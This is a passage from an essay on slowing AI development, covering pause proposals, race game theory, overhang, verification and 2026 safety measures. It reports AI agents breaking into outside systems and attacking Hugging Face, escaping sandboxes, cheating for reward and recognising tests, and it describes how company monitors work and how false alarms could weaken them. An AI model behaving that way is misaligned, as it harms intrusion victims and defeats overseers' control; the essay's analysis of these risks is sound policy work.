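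This also makes a single estimate of AI risk less useful. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, another reader gives the example of an asteroid that people are certain to deflect. The chance of an impact would be close to zero only because people would deflect it, so the low number would be no reason to do nothing. Similarly, a forecast that already assumes good precautions can't be used to judge whether those precautions are worth taking.

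But people still need to know how much the precautions achieve. If the loss in the example were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the careful project would be worth about −1,900, and its risk would have to fall below roughly one in 1,000 for it to be worth building. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In a 2023 interview he put the risk at 10% to 25%, according to Häggström. A careful developer still decides how much risk other people face, so the objection about consent remains.

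One company's care also has a limited effect on the total risk. If five companies each create an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one of them cuts its own risk to 0.2%, the total falls only to 7.9%, but if all five do so, it falls to 1%. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy good practices, and he now wants legislation as well. He admits that being ahead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field. If the careful company's success made the other four hurry and raised their risks to 3% each, the total would be 11.6%, which is higher than if it had taken no extra care.

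## What is the case for going slower?

Rushing can make every company's AI more dangerous, so getting all of them to slow down could reduce the total risk. The head of Anthropic now argues for a slowdown, and so do people with a different goal, who think Anthropic should stop building more capable AI altogether. They use many of the same arguments.

### Four proposals

Public debate often confuses four proposals. They differ in whether work on more capable AI stops, and in what would let it start again:

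- Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies improve or deploy AI, without stopping. Amodei proposes this, and writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".
- A temporary pause stops the training or deployment of more capable AI for a while. An open letter in March 2023 asked for one of at least six months, and the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends one that a single company could begin.
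- A ban until conditions are met has no end date, but its supporters say in advance what would end it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, calls for one.
- An indefinite halt has neither an end date nor agreed conditions for ending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want one on the development of superintelligence, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants one on the biggest training runs.

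A six-month pause ends by itself unless its supporters persuade everyone again to extend it, whereas an indefinite halt continues until someone makes a good enough case for ending it. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström would accept either an indefinite halt or a ban that lasts until there are guarantees of safety. He sees only two other ways for humanity to survive, and both depend on luck. Either progress stalls by itself, or AI turns out to be much easier to make safe than people expected.

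### How the argument developed

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) addressed people who already feared that AI might destroy humanity, many of whom hoped to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one. Grace, who later led the largest survey of AI researchers on these risks, thought they should also consider not building such machines, at least while nobody knew how dangerous they would be. She answered the objection that this was impossible by pointing to other technologies that people had held back, such as human cloning. The comparison is imperfect, since cloning never offered companies or armies rewards comparable to those of AI. She also doubted that AI was an ordinary arms race, because a country gains nothing by winning if its machine then kills everyone.

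Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), but no leading company paused.

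Yudkowsky and Soares went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training shapes an AI's behaviour without letting developers choose its goals, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to kill everyone, and that nobody would get a second try. They think six extra months are little use if no one knows how to solve the problem, so they want an international treaty to stop the work. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted in a follow-up of the same name that the book's admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. The argument depends heavily on the premise that developers can't choose an AI's goals through training. Anthropic's sandbox results show that training can greatly change what a model does, but they don't reveal its goals.

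The *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from the Future of Life Institute, appeared the following month. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Companies could keep selling today's agents under such a ban. But the statement doesn't specify how much agreement is enough or who would decide when a system counted as superintelligence.

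Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, made a version of the argument in a September 2026 essay. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a large group of agents could behave.

### Did slowing down make sense in 2023?

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early. In the "Why Pace?" section of his essay, he says the question was always what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents, or deceive, cheat or hack much. He compares trying to make them safe by slowing down to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study how it happens. He believes that even an extra year or two before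 models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims people intend.

He is right about this kind of research, and Bostrom's timing models also favor saving most of the delay until the system exists.

But in their 2023 letter, the people who wanted a pause asked AI companies and outside experts to spend it writing shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check that companies followed them. They also asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. None of this required having an agent to study. In 2026, OpenAI ran tests without its usual monitoring, and those tests led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor with a rule to enforce might have caught the missing monitoring. Grace's reason for delay didn't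 depend on research, since she wanted people to avoid building a machine whose dangers they didn't understand.

Six months would probably have been too short to do all this. In November 2026 Amodei was still asking for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing. This also counts against his claim, because if governments had started earlier, they might have had those laws in place before agents began breaking into companies.

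### What more time could achieve

People now give at least five reasons for going slower. Each depends on different assumptions, so evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

Amodei's main reason for going slower is that safety research needs time. This assumes that what researchers learn from today's agents will apply to more capable ones, and that companies will use the time to learn it. The case would be weaker if new models kept failing in ways researchers couldn't have foreseen from older models, or if safety improved just as fast without a slowdown. There is some evidence that it does, since sandbox violations fell sharply between Mythos 5 and its successor even though Anthropic's research was speeding up. That evidence is weaker because the newer models often suspect that they are being tested.

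A slower pace would also give people a better chance to notice and fix a harm while it is small. This works only if small failures come before large ones and have similar causes, and if people notice them in time. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, and Anthropic didn't disclose it until the end of July at the earliest. By then the length of tasks that agents could finish had probably grown about threefold. If a company needs six months to find and fix a fault but releases a new model every two months, it will release two more models with the same fault before the repair is ready. With six months between releases, the repair will be ready for the next model.

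Better monitoring would weaken this argument. If companies could reliably spot a failure within hours and stop every agent involved, they could learn from small failures without slowing down much. OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time, but nobody has shown that it would catch a different kind of attack.

The argument about recursive self-improvement is that AI could speed up research without speeding up the people who check the results. Suppose outside evaluators need three months to examine a model, and a company trains a new one every six months. If the company doubles its pace, the evaluators finish each examination just as the next model arrives. If it triples its pace, a new model arrives every two months, and after a year the evaluators have examined four of the six models. METR considers both speedups plausible for Anthropic.

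Hiring more evaluators could solve the problem in this example, and AI could help with their work. If evidence showed that AI speeds up safety checks as much as it speeds up research, there would be less reason to slow down. METR already relies on AI agents to read long records, though it finds that the agents are often unreliable. People would need some way to check the agents' work, especially if the agents were copies of the model they were examining.

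Workers and institutions also need time to adapt. In a hypothetical occupation of 100,000 people, 4,000 retire or leave each year, and AI eventually removes the need for 40,000 of the jobs. If this takes ten years, employers can make the cuts by not replacing people who leave. If it takes two, only 8,000 will have left, and another 32,000 will lose their jobs. Going slower would spread out the harm to young people who wanted to enter the occupation, but would not remove it. The argument also depends on governments, schools and companies using the time to prepare. Evidence that displaced workers quickly found similar jobs, or that institutions never prepare until a technology is in wide use, would weaken it.

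A final argument is that people should have a say in a decision that affects all of them. Amodei agrees that society needs more time for public debate. *When the Machine Builds Cities of Sand* (Bihorac, 2026) reports a complaint by the historian Heather Cox Richardson that companies are making the decision and telling the public about a future they never consulted it about. Going slower wouldn't by itself give anyone a vote, but elected governments can't easily regulate a technology that changes several times while they draft a law. This argument would be much weaker if well-informed voters chose to go faster, or if companies slowed down and governments still did nothing.

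### What the public thinks

Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

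Other polls found much the same. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Only 19% thought the pace was about right, probably in part because 16% weren't sure. In early May, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to YouGov (2026). These polls asked somewhat different questions, but they give no sign that the summer's break-ins turned many more people against the pace of AI, which most of the public already thought was too fast.

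In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, and voters aged 65 and over were more likely to say so than those under 30. Another Fox News poll asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage risks to the United States, and advancing rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, but voters over 65 were more likely than younger ones to favor speed. The mention of China may explain the reversal, although the polls also differed in other ways, such as asking about AI's use in one and its development in the other.

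None of these questions was about whether companies should stop training new models. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast might want anything from stronger job protections to a worldwide ban. The pollsters also didn't ask what people would give up for a slower pace, such as earlier medical treatments. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half said the same about promoting technological innovation. So public opinion supports some kind of slowdown much more clearly than it supports any one of the four proposals. The polls also covered only Americans, whose opinions can't substitute for the consent of everyone else at risk.

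### Slow down or stop?

People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare it to driving in fog. *Stop AI Now* borrows Bengio's image of a driver who may be approaching a cliff and can't see far enough to brake in time unless the car is going very slowly. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines a car travelling at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see an outstretched hand. He says Amodei wants to slow down to 50 km/h when he should stop the car.

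Slowing AI development is enough only if developers get sufficient warning before a system becomes dangerous, just as slowing a car in fog is enough only if the driver can see far enough ahead to stop. Ignoring reaction time, a car on a dry road needs about 39 metres to brake from 90 km/h and about 12 metres from 50, so slowing to 50 would save a driver who can see 20 metres ahead but not one who can see half a metre. Amodei thinks current models provide a great deal of insight into what can go wrong. But OpenAI learned of the July break-in only after the victim had reported it publicly, and models that recognise tests make dangers harder to detect in advance.

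The comparison leaves out any downside to stopping. If a passenger were dying, the driver might have good reason to creep forward toward a hospital. A stopped driver also needs some way to find the edge, such as getting out and walking ahead. With AI, that would mean studying existing models and building safer ones. If developers learned nothing about more powerful systems from this work, they would never know when it was safe to continue.

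Häggström now thinks his comparison was too generous. In November Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it wouldn't use the model for research on making future models more capable. If six more generations remain before AI is beyond anyone's control, the promise would delay that moment by 6 × 14 = 84 days, and even this assumes that no other progress happens during the wait. Häggström says the proposal amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

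Amodei also wants a longer waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Over six generations that would add 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the extra year or two that he considers so valuable. Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei denies that Anthropic is on such a course. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

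Hendrycks proposes a pause that would keep some of those benefits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that, at a conference in November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and building specialised ones, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They would spend the time making current models more reliable and secure, and helping to repair weaknesses in vital infrastructure. Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules, but says AI companies blocked them for years.

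This would sacrifice much less than giving up AI. The wholesaler could keep its invoice agent, and biologists could keep using AlphaFold. Hendrycks adds that the leading companies, apart from Google, have few people working on healthcare, and that some have at most one. That is a fair criticism of companies that promise cures, but a halt could still delay many cures, because Amodei expects them to come from the more capable general models that Hendrycks wants to stop. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected at the same event that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

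Some people worry that a halt might never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this strange. She compares it to a burning person's refusal to let anyone put out the fire, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters say, people will hardly forget it. She also thinks stopping too little is a far greater danger than stopping too much. This is more convincing on the impersonal view than for someone who would die before the halt ended.

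Advocates of a slowdown also disagree about what a company should do if its competitors won't stop. Häggström supports SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander would also like a pause but opposes SURA as a main strategy. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people should generally stop building something that might kill everyone, but he thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

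The sharpest disagreement is about Alexander's fallback plan, in which the safer companies increase their lead, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and release a safe system shortly before the others catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this is the same as racing in practice. He applies a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that considered itself responsible followed the plan, they would all speed up.

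Irving thinks Alexander has argued against a weak version of the plan for one company to stop alone. In the version Irving prefers, a leading company stops its research on new capabilities, moves those employees to alignment and products, and starts again if other companies don't follow. It would lose some of its lead but keep its staff and its existing business. Some people think it would be easier to get each company to promise that it will pause if its competitors do. Irving doubts this, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing, which companies rarely do. His own plan has a similar weakness, since the company would need to judge whether its competitors had stopped before deciding whether to start again.

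## What could go wrong with slowing down?

Someone who accepts every argument for a slower pace can still expect an actual slowdown to do harm, because a company or country that stops can't be sure its competitors will too. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that the day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

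### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race but set out the case for it first. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of thinking. Supporters of racing make four assumptions about it:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will be able to dominate them.
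- A country's security depends on who wins, since an authoritarian winner might end free elections for good.
- At least one rival is racing already, or soon will be.

Supporters of a faster pace add that it brings the benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study. They also think a small lead could become a huge one once AI improves itself.

The table treats this as a game between two countries and shows one country's payoffs. The third column uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the pro-racing view. The fourth adds the risk of a catastrophe, with invented figures. Each country that races has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −10 to both, so the chance is about 20% if both race.

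| This country | Its rival | Payoff without a catastrophe | Payoff with a 10% risk from each racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 2.6 |
| Races | Races | 2 | −0.4 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | −1 |

In the third column, racing is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

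The risk of catastrophe lowers the value of racing alone to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 from slowing together. A country that expects its rival to slow should slow too. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, since racing gives −0.4 and slowing gives −1. Game theorists call this coordination game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. With these numbers, a country should slow if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to slow.

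If each racer's risk is below about 7%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 14%, slowing is better even if the rival races, because the danger a second racer adds outweighs the benefit of racing. Two governments that disagree about the risk may therefore face different incentives. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 1%, the second will race, and the first will race too once it realises this.

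Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a stag hunt. They lower the payoff for racing together because of the dangers, lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt the winner could dominate, and raise the payoff for slowing together because cooperation has its own benefits. They warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the case that most worries people who want to race.

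### Would the winner dominate?

The two philosophers doubt that finishing first would be enough. If AI advances through many small levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep, because spies can steal a model and competitors can train their own models on its answers. A country about to lose might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. Rapid self-improvement could create a large lead, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the leading system, in which case no country would win.

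A race could also make nuclear war more likely. If AI helped one country find another's submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be quicker to read an ambiguous signal as an attack. Faster AI progress gives governments less time to negotiate about this risk.

Supporters of racing are right that safety researchers need advanced models. But if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a newer one replaces it.

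Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that none of this is conclusive, since companies might learn to protect their models and data centres. Their 2025 claim that no real race was under way is also weaker now. They pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier AI, that researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and that developers let anyone download many leading models. Developers still release such models, but Trump now talks about AI as a race that one country will win.

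### Rivals who cut corners

Competition can make developers careless even if all of them fear a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will work if it wins the race. If the winner's AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins.

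Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss are equal when

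s = μ ÷ (e × n)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses full safety.

With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The risk is higher with more teams because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and in a race with many teams it will probably lose. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

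They also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If two bitter rivals with μ at 1 know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who knows that a competitor is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Inspections wouldn't necessarily have this effect, because inspectors could report whether a rival is keeping its safety promises without revealing how capable its AI is. The model leaves out such promises, so it doesn't test the effect of checking them.

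### China's objection

Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. In the same essay he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He said a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

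Beijing called this fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. He asked all parties to promote its "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

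The complaint has some force, though China had an obvious interest in making it. Suppose China values a joint slowdown at 2 instead of 3, because it would be stuck in second place. Racing alone is worth 2.6 even with the 10% risk, so China would have no reason to join, however much it trusted the United States. Amodei could answer that an American lead lets American companies spend some time on safety without falling behind. Chip controls make it easier for the United States to slow down alone but harder for the two countries to slow down together.

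Chinese officials haven't rejected all limits. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Later in September, after President Xi's visit to the United States, Ambassador Xie Feng said that the countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and that they had agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would propose an incident warning system, as Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. A warning system wouldn't itself slow development, but it could help build the trust that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

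### Checking that a rival has slowed

An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that limits adopted by one company or country would be hard to maintain until the United States, China and the leading developers negotiated together. But he pointed out that the danger of nuclear weapons eventually led rival powers to negotiate.

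Verification means checking whether each side is keeping an agreement. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such data centres would be relatively easy to monitor. But they warn that inspectors might learn secrets while checking, and that better algorithms might let developers train powerful models in smaller, less conspicuous places.

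Verification only detects cheating, so an agreement also needs penalties. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains 1 by racing while its rival slows. A penalty of more than 1 would remove that temptation if inspectors always caught cheats. If they caught only half, the penalty would need to exceed 2.

In 2025, Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed a harsher alternative called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this might gain time, but that a government could mistakenly bomb a data centre and start a nuclear war. They leave open whether the threat would be worth making.

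### Overhang

Even if everyone kept an agreement to pause, computing power or methods could build up in the meantime and allow a sudden jump when the pause ended. This problem, called overhang, is central to the AI researcher Nora Belrose's case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Most proposals would stop work on AI models but let chipmakers carry on, because computer graphics and many sciences need the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems could run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years.

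If developers could use all of this at once, they might have no time to find and correct a fault in one model before a far more capable one arrived. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps in capability.

By the same arithmetic, a short pause looks much less dangerous. Better chips would add about 15% in six months and 74% in two years, although better algorithms could add more. A government could also end a long pause in stages. If it let developers double the size of their largest training runs every six months, they would take two years to use up a 16-fold overhang. Belrose doubts that politicians would end a pause so gradually, especially with rival countries catching up. Pacing mostly avoids the problem, because developers keep releasing slightly better models and learning from them.

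Belrose also expected progress without a pause to be gradual, since each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. That was reasonable in 2023, but AI has since begun to speed up AI research. Going ahead could therefore also lead to the kind of jump she feared from a pause, though it hasn't yet.

### Who would carry on

A pause in some countries might move dangerous work instead of stopping it. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, that the least careful researchers would join foreign companies, and that governments outside the pause would pay to attract them. If a pause stops 80% of dangerous work and the other 20% moves to developers who are five times as careless, the total danger stays the same. If those developers are three times as careless, it falls by 40%.

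Bostrom points out that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI development from civilian companies to the armed forces. He expects this to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. A small group might also find it easier to use AI to seize power. An international agreement could forbid military development too, but governments would have to give up the secrecy they usually demand for weapons.

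A pause could also prolong dangers that more advanced AI would have reduced. Criminals would still have today's models, for example, while network defenders waited for better ones. Companies could spend the time repairing vital systems, as Hendrycks proposes, but nobody knows whether this would make up for the lack of better models.

### Too early, or for too long

If governments impose a pause too early to achieve much, people may decide that pauses are pointless and refuse one later when it would help. Bostrom puts this first on his list of ways a pause could backfire. He also worries about rules that create paperwork without reducing the risk. Belrose gives the example of a law that defines a frontier model by its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. A company could get round the law by building a model that makes better use of fewer parameters. Safety researchers might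 have to wait for official permission to run their experiments.

The opposite danger is that a temporary pause never ends. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. It could happen even without procrastination, if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades. Each new group of leaders would then have a good reason to extend the pause.

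A pause on AI could become permanent, though some scientific pauses have ended. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed under safety rules after a conference the following year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause in 2017. Both pauses covered narrow fields in which researchers were eager to resume. AI companies would be at least as eager, but a pause on AI might also have much more public support. An expiry date would keep the pause from becoming permanent, but it might end the pause before AI was safe.

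Bostrom finds the idea of the leading company pausing relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. A company that is three months ahead can't spend six months on extra testing and still be first.

A sudden stop could also damage the economy. Bostrom fears a recession that makes people more hostile to one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Investors might sell even if a pause were brief, because they couldn't be sure it would end. A gradual and predictable slowdown would give them more time to adjust.

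### How much surveillance would it take?

According to Constantin, Max Hodak objected at the November 2026 conference that enforcing a ban on AI training would take a surveillance state. Belrose had gone further in 2023, arguing that a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. She would therefore oppose a worldwide pause even if it worked.

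The amount of surveillance depends on how small a dangerous project can be. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today. If chips keep improving at the rate Belrose cites, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed every year, the same run will need

100,000 ÷ (4 × 32) ≈ 780 chips

after five years, and about six chips after ten. The rate for algorithms is invented, but some such decline is likely. Inspectors could hardly miss a building with 100,000 chips. To find six, they might have to search offices and homes.

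Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a two-year pause on the largest training runs and much stronger against a decades-long ban. Supporters of a long ban could try to stop the decline too, as Yudkowsky and Soares would by banning research into better AI algorithms, but governments would then have to police what scientists study and publish. The decline would also happen without a ban, so if six chips were ever enough to build something catastrophic, governments would probably want to watch small projects anyway, unless safer AI could protect people from them.

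### Which predictions can now be checked?

Belrose made ten predictions about what would happen if Western governments imposed a pause. No Western government has imposed one, so her predictions about illegal laboratories, emigrating researchers and conflict over when to end the pause are still untested.

Events since 2023 support her doubts about the timing. She argued that a pause would limit safety researchers to models no more capable than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well. Amodei now agrees that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous agents from them. Her optimism about training seems less well supported. She argued that training would almost certainly remove an AI's secret harmful plans because they earn no reward, but OpenAI's agents learned to cheat because cheating did earn rewards.

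Her forecast that governments wouldn't agree on a global pause has been right so far. Trump refused to slow down, and Beijing attacked Amodei's proposal. The US and China have begun talks, but these concern incidents and misuse.

Bostrom feared that if developers ignored calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed, the people who made those calls would lose credibility. Developers did ignore the 2023 letter, but the idea of a pause has gained support. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international system for slowing development.

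Bostrom also feared that leading companies would unite to play down the risks. Instead, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slowdown in September 2026, although Hendrycks says companies spent years blocking narrower rules. Bostrom was also worried that opinion would become polarised, but most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

The evidence is mixed on the warning that a push for a pause would intensify competition between countries. Amodei's essay drew hostile replies from both capitals, but Xie said the two governments held their first AI dialogue during Xi's visit later that month.

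### Which kind of slowdown does each objection count against?

Even a perfectly designed worldwide slowdown would delay AI's benefits, so some people would die who might have lived. It would also prolong any danger that better AI could have removed. These are reasons against any slowdown, to be weighed against the risk it would remove.

The fears of losing to China and of work moving to careless developers abroad are mainly arguments against slowing down alone. Both arguments weaken as more countries join the slowdown. They are also weaker if a company pauses only while it is ahead, or if the danger is so great that a second competitor would make things worse for everyone.

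Most of the other objections apply only to a badly designed pause. Governments can avoid a military exemption, end the pause in stages, and choose a measure that is hard to evade. They can also time the pause for when there is useful work to do during it, and offer China terms that don't lock it into second place. Overhang is mainly a reason against a long pause that ends abruptly. But a government that can't design a pause well may do better to slow development modestly, even if a perfect pause would be safer.

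The risks of surveillance and of a slowdown becoming permanent are harder to avoid through careful design, because they grow as the slowdown gets better at stopping rivals. Closing the gaps that let the least careful developers carry on requires stronger enforcement, and it leaves nowhere for development to continue if the ban lasts too long. A short agreement that covers only the largest data centres avoids much of this trade-off, but only while dangerous AI needs large data centres.

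## How would AI be paced in practice, and what has been done?

No countries have yet agreed to limit work in their largest data centres. Companies and governments took much smaller steps in 2026, and in most cases the company decided for itself how much to slow down. Some of these steps limit who may use a finished model or what it may do without a person watching. Others limit how soon a model may help build its successor, or how much computing power goes into training.

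### Holding back a finished model

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few customers first and lets more people use it as confidence grows. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

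Developers normally decide when to widen access to their models, but in the summer the US government stepped in. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and the government ordered restrictions within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The administration, which opposed international AI rules, probably did more to hold back frontier models that summer than any company's own policy. But it published few rules, so companies must have found it hard to know what would satisfy it.

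Rules about release also can't help while a model is still inside the company. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Stopping agents that misbehave

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic put new limits on what agents can do before a person checks on them, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

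The automatic pause is the useful part, because an agent now stops if nobody is paying attention, whereas in July the agents kept running for days.

False alarms could weaken this protection. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and its monitor raises one false alarm for every 1,000 hours of agent work. Staff would get 20 false alarms an hour, day and night, with half an hour to resolve each one. They might start dismissing alarms without reading them, or make the monitor less sensitive, so that it missed more real attacks. Since the company runs both the agents and the monitor, outsiders wouldn't know that this had happened.

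### Promising to stop at a threshold

A company can also say in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous, test each model for them, and halt if a model has them before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI calls its highest level of risk "critical" and has pledged to pause development at that level until it has better controls. But OpenAI sets the definition of "critical", can change it, and judges whether a model meets it.

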